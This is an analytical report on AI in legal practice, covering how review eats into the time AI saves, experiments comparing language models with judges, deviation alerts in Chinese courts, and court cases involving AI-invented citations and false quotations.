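How a tool presents its answer may also affect how critically people read it. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman criticize chatbots for showing one finished answer and hiding how much their answers can vary. They cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced the sentences that judges and students chose at least as much as precedent did. They also suspect that judges will turn to AI mostly in hard cases, where it is more likely to fail. They propose showing several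 answers side by side, or keeping the original document on the screen and highlighting its important parts.

An experiment with 206 law students gives some support to highlighting. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues found that AI highlighting in legal complaints cut students' time on a task by 30%. A lawyer who reads a highlighted opinion can still see the dissent and the losing argument, but the time saving does not show whether she would catch more of an AI system's mistakes that way.

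Review can also use up the time that AI saves. Suppose a memo takes a lawyer five hours without AI, and AI saves her 28% of that, the largest average saving with o1-preview. The 84 minutes saved are enough to check 16 citations at five minutes each. If the memo has 40 citations and she did no checking along the way, reading the cited pages will take 200 minutes, and the memo will take almost two hours longer than it would have without AI. This calculation overstates the loss if she would have read the same cases anyway while researching without AI. A lawyer who skips the reading therefore saves the most time and is also the most likely to file a bad citation.

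Regular reliance on AI might make lawyers worse reviewers over the years. The Minnesota trial found no loss of understanding, but it measured the effect of a single use of AI on a task that required no searching. The researchers warn that lawyers who routinely delegate to AI may lose the ability to work through a hard question, or never develop it. This fear is reasonable, but no long-term trial has tested it. Salinas and colleagues cite work by Melumad and Yun in which people who read AI summaries remembered slightly less than people who searched the web, though that work did not test legal research. A proper test would follow new lawyers for several years and keep some of them from using AI, which few employers are likely to agree to now.

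## Checking judges' decisions: experiments and court systems

Once a judge has ruled on Ortega's claim, the losing side will want to know whether the ruling is right. Software could help by deciding the same case, so that somebody can compare its answer with the judge's, or by measuring how far the ruling departs from earlier rulings in similar cases. Researchers have tried the first method in experiments, and some Chinese courts have built the second into the systems their judges use.

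### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal adapted from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards those crimes. The judges had an hour to read the facts, both sides' briefs, the statute, the trial judgment and one precedent, and decide whether to uphold the conviction.

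Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that did not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and others received one that did, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendant's behaviour after the war had no obvious bearing on the legal question, so a judge who followed only the law would respond only to the precedent. Spamann and Klöhn later ran the experiment with 91 students.

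In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment's four versions with OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each 25 times. The trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. These rates are calculated from the published differences between the groups.

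| Version of the case | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports the conviction | 65% | 92% | 98% |
| Precedent supports reversal | 86% | 60% | 76% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 56% | 77% | 90% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 93% | 77% | 84% |

The precedent influenced the students and GPT-4o, while the judges responded to the defendant's character. The judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent was against it, though with so few judges this could be chance. The groups differed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported his conviction. In that case, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with 91% of the students and 40% of the judges.

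None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A lawyer checking the rulings in the usual way, by comparing those reasons with the precedent, would have missed what seems to have influenced the result.

The precedent was only persuasive, so the judges were free to depart from it. The 100 runs also came from a single model, so they measure how stable its answers are, not how 100 different judges would decide. In three cases a judge reversed the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it. GPT-4o never made this mistake, but it was not under time pressure.

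Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges, it mentioned the defendant's work for reconciliation but treated it as irrelevant. They also asked it to reason as a legal realist, someone who holds that judges weigh morality and policy as well as rules. It wrote about the realities of modern warfare but still upheld the conviction.

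Most later models also resembled the students, but not all were reliable. GPT-4.1 followed the precedent at one randomness setting and went against it at a slightly lower one. A court that used this model to check its judges could get opposite results by changing this setting, which most judges don't know about. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings, while Gemini 3 Pro followed the precedent and ignored his character at both.

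### A car accident and a cap on damages

Critics objected that a war-crimes appeal is nothing like a judge's ordinary work. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) therefore repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which 61 federal judges considered a case about a car accident. A passenger was severely injured while her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had to decide only which state's law applied.

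Some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a standard, a looser test that leaves more to judgment. Under it, courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived at the time. The accident always happened in one of the two states and the people always lived in the other, so the rule and the standard required opposite answers. The researchers also varied whether the injured passenger or the driver was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

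The judges followed the law, as the researchers defined it, 52% of the time, while GPT-5 followed it in all 200 runs. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on the judges or GPT-5, but the judges' results varied greatly with what the law required.

| What the law required | Judges who followed it, sympathetic passenger | Judges who followed it, sympathetic driver |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: full damages | 100% | 75% |
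| Rule: capped damages | 33% | 100% |
| Standard: full damages | 54% | 75% |
| Standard: capped damages | 18% | 33% |

Each percentage comes from about eight judges on average, so the individual figures are rough. Overall, 31% of the judges applied the cap, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two thirds of her damages, and that the standard gave them room to avoid doing so.

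They also doubt that all the departures under the standard were errors. Under the standard, courts must consider where the injury and the conduct occurred and where the people lived, and according to an official comment, the people's shared home state is only "likely" to matter most. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all happened there. If the standard permitted that reading, GPT-5's perfect score under it partly measures agreement with the researchers. GPT-5 also passed the test under the Wyoming rule, which is a cleaner test.

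GPT-4.1 scored 50%, about the same as the judges, but for a different reason. It always followed the South Dakota standard and never the Wyoming rule, apparently because it chose the state where both people lived regardless of what the law required.

A correct answer can also go out of date. The Kansas supreme court struck down the cap in 2019, after Klerman and Spamann had run their experiment. GPT-5 was right to apply the cap because the experiment's materials treated it as current law. In a real case today, the same answer would be wrong, and software that checked a judge's ruling would have to find the 2019 decision. Neither experiment tested this kind of search, because the researchers supplied all the law.

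### Whether closer rule-following makes a better judge

Posner and Saran reject the conclusion, drawn by many readers of the first study, that GPT-4o was a better judge than the humans. They do so mainly because the model decided like the students. If following precedent more closely made someone a better judge, they argue, law students would be better judges than professionals. They also think judges are useful when they depart from a rule, because legislatures cannot foresee every case and softening a harsh result may help keep the law acceptable to the public.

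The best evidence for the opposing view comes from a study of bail in New York by Kleinberg and colleagues. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model predicted this risk better than the judges, and using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because many also considered how serious the alleged crime was, which the legislature had deliberately excluded, and people spent time in jail as a result. Someone who thinks elected legislators should make such choices would call this a mistake.

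Posner and Saran reply that few legal disputes depend on one measurable quantity. This is true, and it limits how far the bail result extends. Their argument from the students is weaker, because a student could be much worse than a judge at running a trial, assessing a witness or noticing that a rule has produced an absurd result, and still be better at ignoring whether a defendant is likeable.

The departures from the rules are easier to defend in one experiment than in the other. A judge could openly argue that a cap on damages is unjust, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down such caps. Reversing a war-crimes conviction because the defendant later joined a reconciliation commission is much harder to justify, though his remorse might conceivably be evidence of his intentions during the war. Following the rules more closely therefore looks like an improvement in the war-crimes experiment,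 but whether it is one in the damages experiment depends on legal philosophy.

Posner and Saran would let AI decide some low-stakes disputes in which rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. The fairness experiments described earlier suggest the public would accept this. This arrangement would leave open how a reviewing judge should recognise cases in which the rule should not be followed.

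### Compulsory searches in China

China has gone furthest in comparing judges' rulings with earlier ones, although its courts once had rules against citing earlier decisions. Xu's *Rethinking China's Emerging Case Law System* describes how this changed. In 2010 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, created a category of Guiding Cases, which it selects and edits. It told all other courts to "consult and follow" them in cases with similar facts and legal issues. There were only 229 Guiding Cases by May 2024, while Chinese courts resolved 28.7 million cases in 2020 alone.

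The Supreme People's Court therefore also told judges to look for other similar cases. China Justice Observer describes an early instruction to search for similar and related cases before giving judgment. A national rule that took effect on July 31, 2020 requires a search in four situations:

- the case is going to the court's adjudication committee, an internal body that discusses certain cases
- the court's president or a division head is supervising the case
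- no clear legal rule applies, or courts have applied the rules inconsistently
- a search seems necessary for any other reason

Under this rule, a similar case is any judgment in force that resembles the new one in its basic facts, main points of dispute, application of law or "other aspects", a phrase that could cover almost anything. Judges search the Guiding Cases first, then the Supreme People's Court's own judgments and the cases it has published as typical, then the judgments of their province's high court, and finally those of their own court and the other courts above it. They may stop at the first level that contains a similar case.

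Unlike an ordinary similarity search, this order takes account of a court's rank. But it lets a judge stop at a loosely similar Guiding Case without seeing a much closer decision from a lower court. Judges must consult and follow a Guiding Case, but may use the other cases for reference.

Since 2024 the Supreme People's Court has also run a database of cases that it has reviewed and approved. Supreme People's Court Monitor reports that the database contains 4,338 edited cases, not the original judgments. A judge who relies on it sees only cases that the court has selected and edited.

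Xu examined more than 10,000 judgments, mostly from 2019 to 2021, and found that they often did not show whether judges had met their duty to consider earlier cases. Among 806 cases or groups of linked cases involving a Guiding Case, the court ignored a party's citation 65% of the time. Among 2,883 that mentioned a similar-case search, the court did not respond to a party's request or suggested case 85% of the time. The judges may still have searched, because they usually put the results in an internal file that the parties and their lawyers cannot see.

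Xu found no appeal court that had openly overturned a ruling because the lower court failed to follow a Guiding Case. Some did send cases back because the judge had not done a case search, so they enforced the search procedure more firmly than any particular result.

Some judges also use the search to establish facts, which is unusual in other countries. One looked up the typical daily compensation for an owner who could not use their lorry. Others check how often a customer has claimed compensation for faulty goods, to decide whether that person is an ordinary consumer or makes a living from such claims.

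### What happens when a draft triggers an alert

A deviation alert automatically makes the comparison that a search leaves to the judge. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some Chinese courts were trying to develop an "abnormal judgment warning" for rulings that differed significantly from those in similar cases. In its 2022 guidance, the Supreme People's Court encouraged such warnings but said that AI must never decide a case in the judge's place.

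The high court of Jiangsu province has a platform that does this for criminal sentences, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025). The theft case below, its numbers and the formula in step 4 are invented, but the first five steps follow the institute's account of the platform:

1. The platform reads the electronic case file, which shows the amount stolen, a confession and no earlier convictions.
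2. It predicts a sentence of 12 months.
3. The judge drafts a sentence of 18 months.
4. The platform calculates a "deviance ratio" from the two sentences. If this is the difference divided by the prediction, it is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%.
5. The ratio exceeds a fixed threshold, here 30%, so the judge receives a warning.
6. The judge changes the sentence or justifies it to the court's leadership.

In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo uses fieldwork and documents to study China's computerised courts. He reports that judges must justify a deviation before they can proceed, and that some platforms propose a correction. He also found that authorities inside the courts, rather than the law, often define which cases count as similar.

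That definition can determine, before the judge starts writing, whether a warning appears. Suppose the thief was a carer who stole from a patient with dementia. A sentence of 18 months looks severe compared with all thefts of about the same amount, but it may be normal compared with only thefts by carers, in which case no warning appears. Raising the threshold from 30% to 60% would also remove the warning, without any change in the law or the facts.

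Luo believes the alerts create a presumption against independent reasoning. One provincial high court told him it was moving from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Fan (2025), in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Constant View"), similarly argues that digital supervision lets court managers follow judges' work at every stage, and that this pushes judges towards uniformity in form only.

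Xu's finding that judges mostly ignore citations of earlier cases seems to conflict with Luo's account of warnings putting pressure on judges. They could both be right, since a judge can ignore a party's citation in the published judgment and still change a draft after a warning that the party never sees. But Luo gives no figures for how often judges change their drafts, so the strength of the pressure is unknown.

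### Results from Shanghai and Shenzhen

Prosecutors and judges in Shanghai use the 206 System, which compares a criminal case with past verdicts on more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the accused, and recommends a sentence. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin analysed data from the city's prosecution service and found that cases handled with AI took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those made without it.

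Better recommendations are only one possible explanation for the higher acceptance rate. The 206 System also gives judges its own recommendations, so a prosecutor and a judge may agree because both have seen the same number. Prosecutors may also have used AI more in simple cases, which would take less time and cause fewer disagreements anyway. Wu and Lin's summary does not rule out either of these alternatives, and a judge's accepting a recommendation does not show that the sentence was right.

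Their fieldwork suggests that the number itself may have influence. When prosecutors saw the system's recommendation first, they found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence. Psychologists call this anchoring. The recommendation can also influence defendants, because prosecutors may show it to them while negotiating a guilty plea. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often do not know that the prosecutor is using it, so they can hardly point out anything it has missed.

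According to Shenzhen's intermediate court, judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). The court's AI system covers 85 procedures, from filing to preparing documents, and courts in dozens of other cities are due to adopt it.

Earlier figures show why such averages need careful interpretation. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports that in the first three full months after the system's introduction, Shenzhen's courts resolved 31% more civil and commercial cases, while the number per judge rose by 48.5%, from 33 to 49 a month. If both figures cover the same courts, about 12% fewer judges were handling these cases (1.31 ÷ 1.485 = 0.88), so some of the increase per judge came from dividing the work among fewer people. None of these figures measures how many rulings were correct.

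The system also retrieves precedents and drafts reasoning. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that Shenzhen judges first decide the case, then have the model write reasons for that decision, and then revise them. Deciding first should protect judges from anchoring on the model's output. But a model that writes reasons for whatever decision it is given is a poor check on that decision, and fluent reasons could make a wrong decision harder to spot.

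### Consistent rulings and correct ones

In the invented theft case, the alert cannot distinguish a mistake from a justified sentence. The judge might have drafted 18 months because she misread the amount stolen, or because the victim had dementia, which the platform had not recorded and which may justify the longer sentence. Both produce a ratio of 50% and the same warning. The alert can also miss a legal error. If a new statute had just raised the minimum sentence to 18 months, a judge who applied it would have to explain herself, while one who overlooked it and drafted 12 months would receive no warning.

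Ortega's case has the same problem. Software trained on rulings from before *Sorrel* would flag the first judge to follow it. If the earlier judges were wrong or biased, the software will treat their errors as normal, and each judge who changes a ruling because of a warning will add another example of that error to the record. Wu and Lin warn that AI trained on past verdicts can amplify old injustices in this way.

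A ruling on damages could cause similar confusion. In Guiding Case No. 24, a car hit a pedestrian with brittle bones, and the insurer had to pay in full although the bone condition accounted for 25% of the injury. Courts later cut compensation by as much as 80% to 90% for victims with serious diseases. An alert that compared only the payments would flag those rulings. Somebody would have to decide whether a serious disease differs legally from bones weakened by age before calling the rulings mistakes.

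For this reason Zhou (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视* ("A Rational Look at 'Like Judgments for Like Cases' in Criminal Law"), distinguishes unreasonable differences between sentences from reasonable ones, which keep the punishment in proportion to the crime and better suited to the individual case. An alert that compares only the length of two sentences cannot make this distinction. The reason model could come closer, because it tests whether a new ruling contradicts the ranking of reasons in an earlier one, but someone has to identify those reasons first.

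Consistency still has value, because two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should not receive very different sentences from different judges. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Limits of Sentencing Discretion"), analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments in cases of theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic crime. The identity of the judge explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective norm, a few departed from it significantly, and even fewer did so across several kinds of crime.

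Wu Yuhao proposes concentrating on those few judges. This is a better use of the statistics than warning every judge about every unusual draft. One long sentence may reflect an unusual theft, but a judge who gives long sentences for theft, fraud and robbery over hundreds of cases is unlikely to have received only unusual cases. The comparison still assumes that the other judges usually apply the law correctly, since a judge could stand out by being the only one who does.

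To find out how often alerts are right, researchers would need experts to review a large sample of flagged and unflagged rulings without knowing which were flagged. Published tests are much less thorough. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on AI-Assisted Judicial Decision-Making") describes a model that predicted sentences from 460,486 Chinese judgments and flagged the cases where the actual sentence differed most from its prediction. Legal experts then examined two of the flagged cases, far too few to estimate how many flags were false alarms.

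Software that looks for specific faults could be easier to check than software that measures distance. From December 2022 to June 2023, nine Chinese prosecution offices tried a system that searched criminal judgments for possible errors that would give prosecutors grounds to challenge them. If such a system reports that a sentence is below the legal minimum, a lawyer can check that against the statute.

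It also matters who receives the judge's explanation. Liu (2026), in *The Reason-Giving Obligation of Differentiated Judgments and Its Logical Elaboration*, argues that courts may legitimately treat some similar cases differently, and links this to a duty to give reasons. The defendant can dispute reasons given in the judgment, and an appeal court can assess them. But if the judge gives her reasons only to her superiors, they may decide the matter in private, and the defendant may never learn that a warning changed the sentence.

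Courts can also show judges past sentences without warning them about their own sentences. Cai (2023), in *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案* ("Foreign Experience and a Chinese Plan for Sentencing Information Systems"), describes such systems in countries including Canada, Australia, Japan and Israel. A judge looks up the most similar cases, sees the range of sentences and the factors behind them, and then chooses a sentence. Cai thinks these systems helped make sentencing more consistent. A judge could still anchor on the average, so Wu and Lin's proposal that judges form an initial opinion before consulting AI would be useful here too.

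## False citations in court records

Courts have been dealing with AI research errors since 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first such case to become widely known, two New York lawyers were opposing the dismissal of an injury claim against an airline in federal court. They later said they had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, records that at least six of the cases they cited did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. Searching a legal database for the case names would have shown that all six were fake.

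### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on AI hallucinations in legal work. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin finds decisions through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details. He adds a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, though he includes some decisions in which the court did not confirm that AI was used.

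An entry may record a heavy fine or only a warning. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers were marked as leading to a professional sanction.

The list had 149 cases in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 2,334 by late November 2026.

| Date | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous date |
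|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| July 10, 2025 | 206 | 1.8 |
| Mid-December 2025 | 690 | 3.1 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The recent slowdown also appears when Charlotin sorts the cases by quarter. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better AI models and tools.

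Some of this decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI models deal with missing legal authority, counted 2,203 cases in what is evidently the same database, 1,264 of them from 2026. The other 939 must date from earlier years, yet the database listed only 690 cases in mid-December 2025. A few of the extra 249 may come from the last two weeks of that year, but most are probably older decisions that Charlotin found later. The figures for the autumn of 2026 will probably grow in the same way.

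Better models could plausibly explain a real decline in false citations, although models did not improve steadily before 2026. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the default for free users. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 versions were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer versions also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to check. The experiment ended with GPT-5.1, so it can't show whether 2026 models do better.

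### Who makes the errors

As of October 10, 2026, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases came from the United States. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage is particularly strong there because court information is easier to get, so the US share is weak evidence that Americans make more of these errors than other people.

Vaquill counted 885 American entries (59%) involving people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. Most of the rest involve experts, judges and prosecutors. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by early October.

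The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar collection for the United Kingdom that includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) classifies 64% of its 100 entries as involving people without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes errors more often, which would require knowing how many documents each group had prepared with AI.

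Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40% had no more than 25 lawyers. Small practices may check less because they have fewer staff and cheaper research subscriptions. But Pfefferkorn says such practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful.

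Courts seldom find out which tool produced an error. Only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis.

The database separates invented cases, false quotations, misrepresented cases and reliance on overturned cases. One entry can contain several types. *Mata*, for example, has ten invented authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations, so a count of entries by type would include it three times. There is some evidence that the mix is changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which said in February 2026 that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. The court said this when it fined a lawyer $2,500 for a reply brief with errors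 of this kind (Fifth Circuit, 2026).

### A brief drafted with a professional tool

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), all the faulty citations were to real authorities. John Farris had pleaded guilty to federal charges, and the trial judge had applied the sentencing guidelines' increase for people who lead others in a crime. His court-appointed lawyer appealed the increase.

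| Claim in the brief | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| The guidelines' commentary states that "mere presence or knowledge" does not make someone a participant | No such sentence |
| In *Washington*, the court reversed a similar increase, for a reason that the brief quotes | The court upheld the increase, and the quotation is false |
| In *Anthony*, the court removed an increase because there was no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone | The court removed it because of a counting method, the defendant had admitted directing others, and the quotation is false |

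The judges noticed the problem themselves. They first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Thomson Reuters's AI assistant. When they reviewed the brief, they could not find the three quotations in the cited sources or anything similar elsewhere.

The lawyer said that a member of his staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, which wrote a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours but admitted he had not properly checked it. He had practiced for 40 years without professional discipline. The judges did not establish why a tool connected to Westlaw had invented quotations from decisions that Westlaw holds.

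A database lookup would have found all three sources, and a word-for-word search would have caught the false quotations but not the false account of *Washington*. Somebody had to open that decision and see who had won. At five minutes each, checking the three sources would have taken 15 minutes, though the lawyer would have had to check his other citations too, since he did not know which were wrong. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and ordered new briefs, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision on his sentence.

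Government lawyers have made similar errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a court found that an assistant US attorney had knowingly filed a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings, which came from a generative AI tool.

Even after someone points out a false quotation, a lawyer may leave the underlying error in place. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who deleted the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate description of the cases. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees.

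### Invented cases on both sides

American courts rely on each side to point out the other's mistakes. Neither side did so in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer and a Mississippi city in the Northern District of Mississippi. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find six of the cited cases, four from the city's filings and two from Withers's.

The invented citations looked convincing. One, "*Riley v. City of Tupelo*", had a docket number, a Westlaw number and an exact date in 2023. All four lawyers in the case said they first learned of the false citations in their own documents from the judge's order of December 10, 2025. The opposing lawyers had also received those documents, and either did not look up the cases or did not report what they found.

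The two lawyers who wrote the documents used different tools. Withers's lawyer used First Drafts, a program for drafting legal documents, and said she had not known that AI could invent cases. The judge did not believe her. The city's lawyer, from Texas, used research software built for the states where her firm usually worked. She first said those states did not include Mississippi, then changed her account when the judge expressed concern. Her firm required its lawyers to verify the software's output, but she had not done so. Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature appeared on the documents, and neither local lawyer had checked the citations.

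Looking up the six references would have been enough. After the judge raised the problem, Withers's local lawyer checked every citation her side had filed in that court and found more misstatements of the law, a false quotation and another use of one of the invented cases. A court order may therefore list only some of the errors in a file.

The city's lawyer argued that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases did not exist. The judge gave her no credit for this, quoting an Alabama court that had called the same situation "a stroke of pure luck". Even so, an entry in the database does not show that the legal point was wrong or that the outcome changed. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the hallucinations because they are right on the merits (AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026)).

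Both clients were worse off anyway, because the judge cancelled a trial set for March 23, 2026. In June she removed all four lawyers and gave the clients 60 days to find new ones. By then Withers's lawyer had filed two more documents with invented cases and statutes in a bankruptcy court, about two months after apologising to Judge Aycock.

### Errors in judges' own orders

In October 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, acknowledged that their staff had used AI to prepare orders containing errors. They were answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee.

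According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, Wingate's order named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute, and cited declarations by four people unconnected to the case. Neals's order, in a securities lawsuit, attributed false quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that litigants pointed out the errors and that both judges then withdrew their orders.

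Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI search service Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" (Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025)). In Neals's chambers, a law school intern had used ChatGPT. Both judges said that the orders had gone out without the usual review (Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025)). But both had signed the final rulings (The Washington Times (2025)), so a judge's signature did not show that anyone had checked the contents.

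Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. Neals has banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders, and has added more levels of review. The printed cases should help reviewers catch false quotations and misstated holdings, but they would not have helped with most of the errors in Wingate's order, because those errors concerned the parties, the evidence and a statute. A reviewer would have to compare the draft with the statute and the documents in the case to find them.

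An error in an order can do more damage than one in a brief, which has no legal force. An order binds the parties as soon as the judge issues it, and later lawyers may cite it. The parties to these two cases could easily recognise the errors because they knew who was involved and what the defendants had said. A subtly misstated precedent would have been harder to spot.

### Invented cases in legal databases

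A judge who exposes an invented case may also spread it. In *Mata*, Judge Castel named the false cases and attached a copy of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how Westlaw and Lexis then loaded the full text of *Varghese* along with his opinion and added links to the citations in the invented case, which led to other false cases. Within a few days, both publishers had removed the text, added a warning and replaced the copy with an unsearchable image.

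When an opinion contains a false citation, publishers now routinely leave it in place, because it is part of the court's text, but don't link it to anything. Westlaw adds an editor's note near the top saying that the document discusses unverified citations that were probably generated by AI and did not originate with the court. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", next to a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. It also planned to let users jump to the first suspected false citation and read what was wrong with it.

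Incorrect links have been the hardest problem. Some invented cases carry the volume and page number of a real one, and both databases have occasionally linked the false name to that unrelated decision. A reader who followed such a link might conclude that the cited case existed under a slightly different name.

The precautions seem to have worked for *Varghese*. By June 2026 Shepard's listed 289 citations of *Mata*, but only one other court had cited *Varghese*, and it did so while describing the danger of hallucinated cases.

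AI research tools need similar precautions, because they could retrieve a passage of *Varghese* from the original court file without the page that explains why the case is there. A warning at the top of the document can help only if the software attaches it to every passage.

These warnings also depend on a court recognising the false citation. If a judge relies on an invented case without noticing, publishers have no discussion of it to mark, and the next lawyer will find the false statement of law in a real decision, which may be binding.

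### Why the count is not an error rate

In his interview with Robert, Charlotin concluded that hallucinations are not a major problem because there are relatively few cases. He offers a citation checker, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play the problem down. But in July 2025 he had told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than his database contained.

The error rate is the share of documents prepared with AI that contain false citations. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026) instead compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or one in about 42,000. Errors look extremely rare in this comparison partly because many of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI, and some involved no legal research at all. The 955 also include only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Clio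 sells AI tools to lawyers, so it benefits if errors look rare.

Nobody knows how many court documents involve AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports an attempt to estimate this for complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. The researchers calibrated AI-detection software on filings from Charlotin's database and a set of control documents. They found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. An error rate based on such estimates could therefore vary almost tenfold for the same number of errors.

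The number of undetected errors is just as uncertain, and it changes as courts become more alert. Suppose people file 10,000 documents with false citations in one year, and courts discuss 5% of them in writing, or 500. The next year, better tools reduce the number to 6,000, but courts check more carefully and discuss 10%, or 600. The database would show a 20% increase even though the number of these documents fell by 40%. These numbers are invented, but courts do seem to be paying more attention. Nine days after Judge Aycock ordered the lawyers in *Withers* to explain themselves, her court sanctioned lawyers in two other cases over AI misuse.

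A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote in 2025 that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations generated by AI (Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

Lists made in the same week also differ. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 889 American decisions with the Lexis warning and 797 with Westlaw's, while Charlotin's list had 1,058. All three include only cases where a court discussed the problem, so even a complete combined list would omit errors that nobody noticed.

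Misgrounded citations are harder to notice than invented ones, so the ratio of misgrounded to invented citations is probably higher than court records suggest. This makes the decline in 2026 hard to interpret. If AI tools now invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, the recorded count could fall while the actual number of errors stayed the same.

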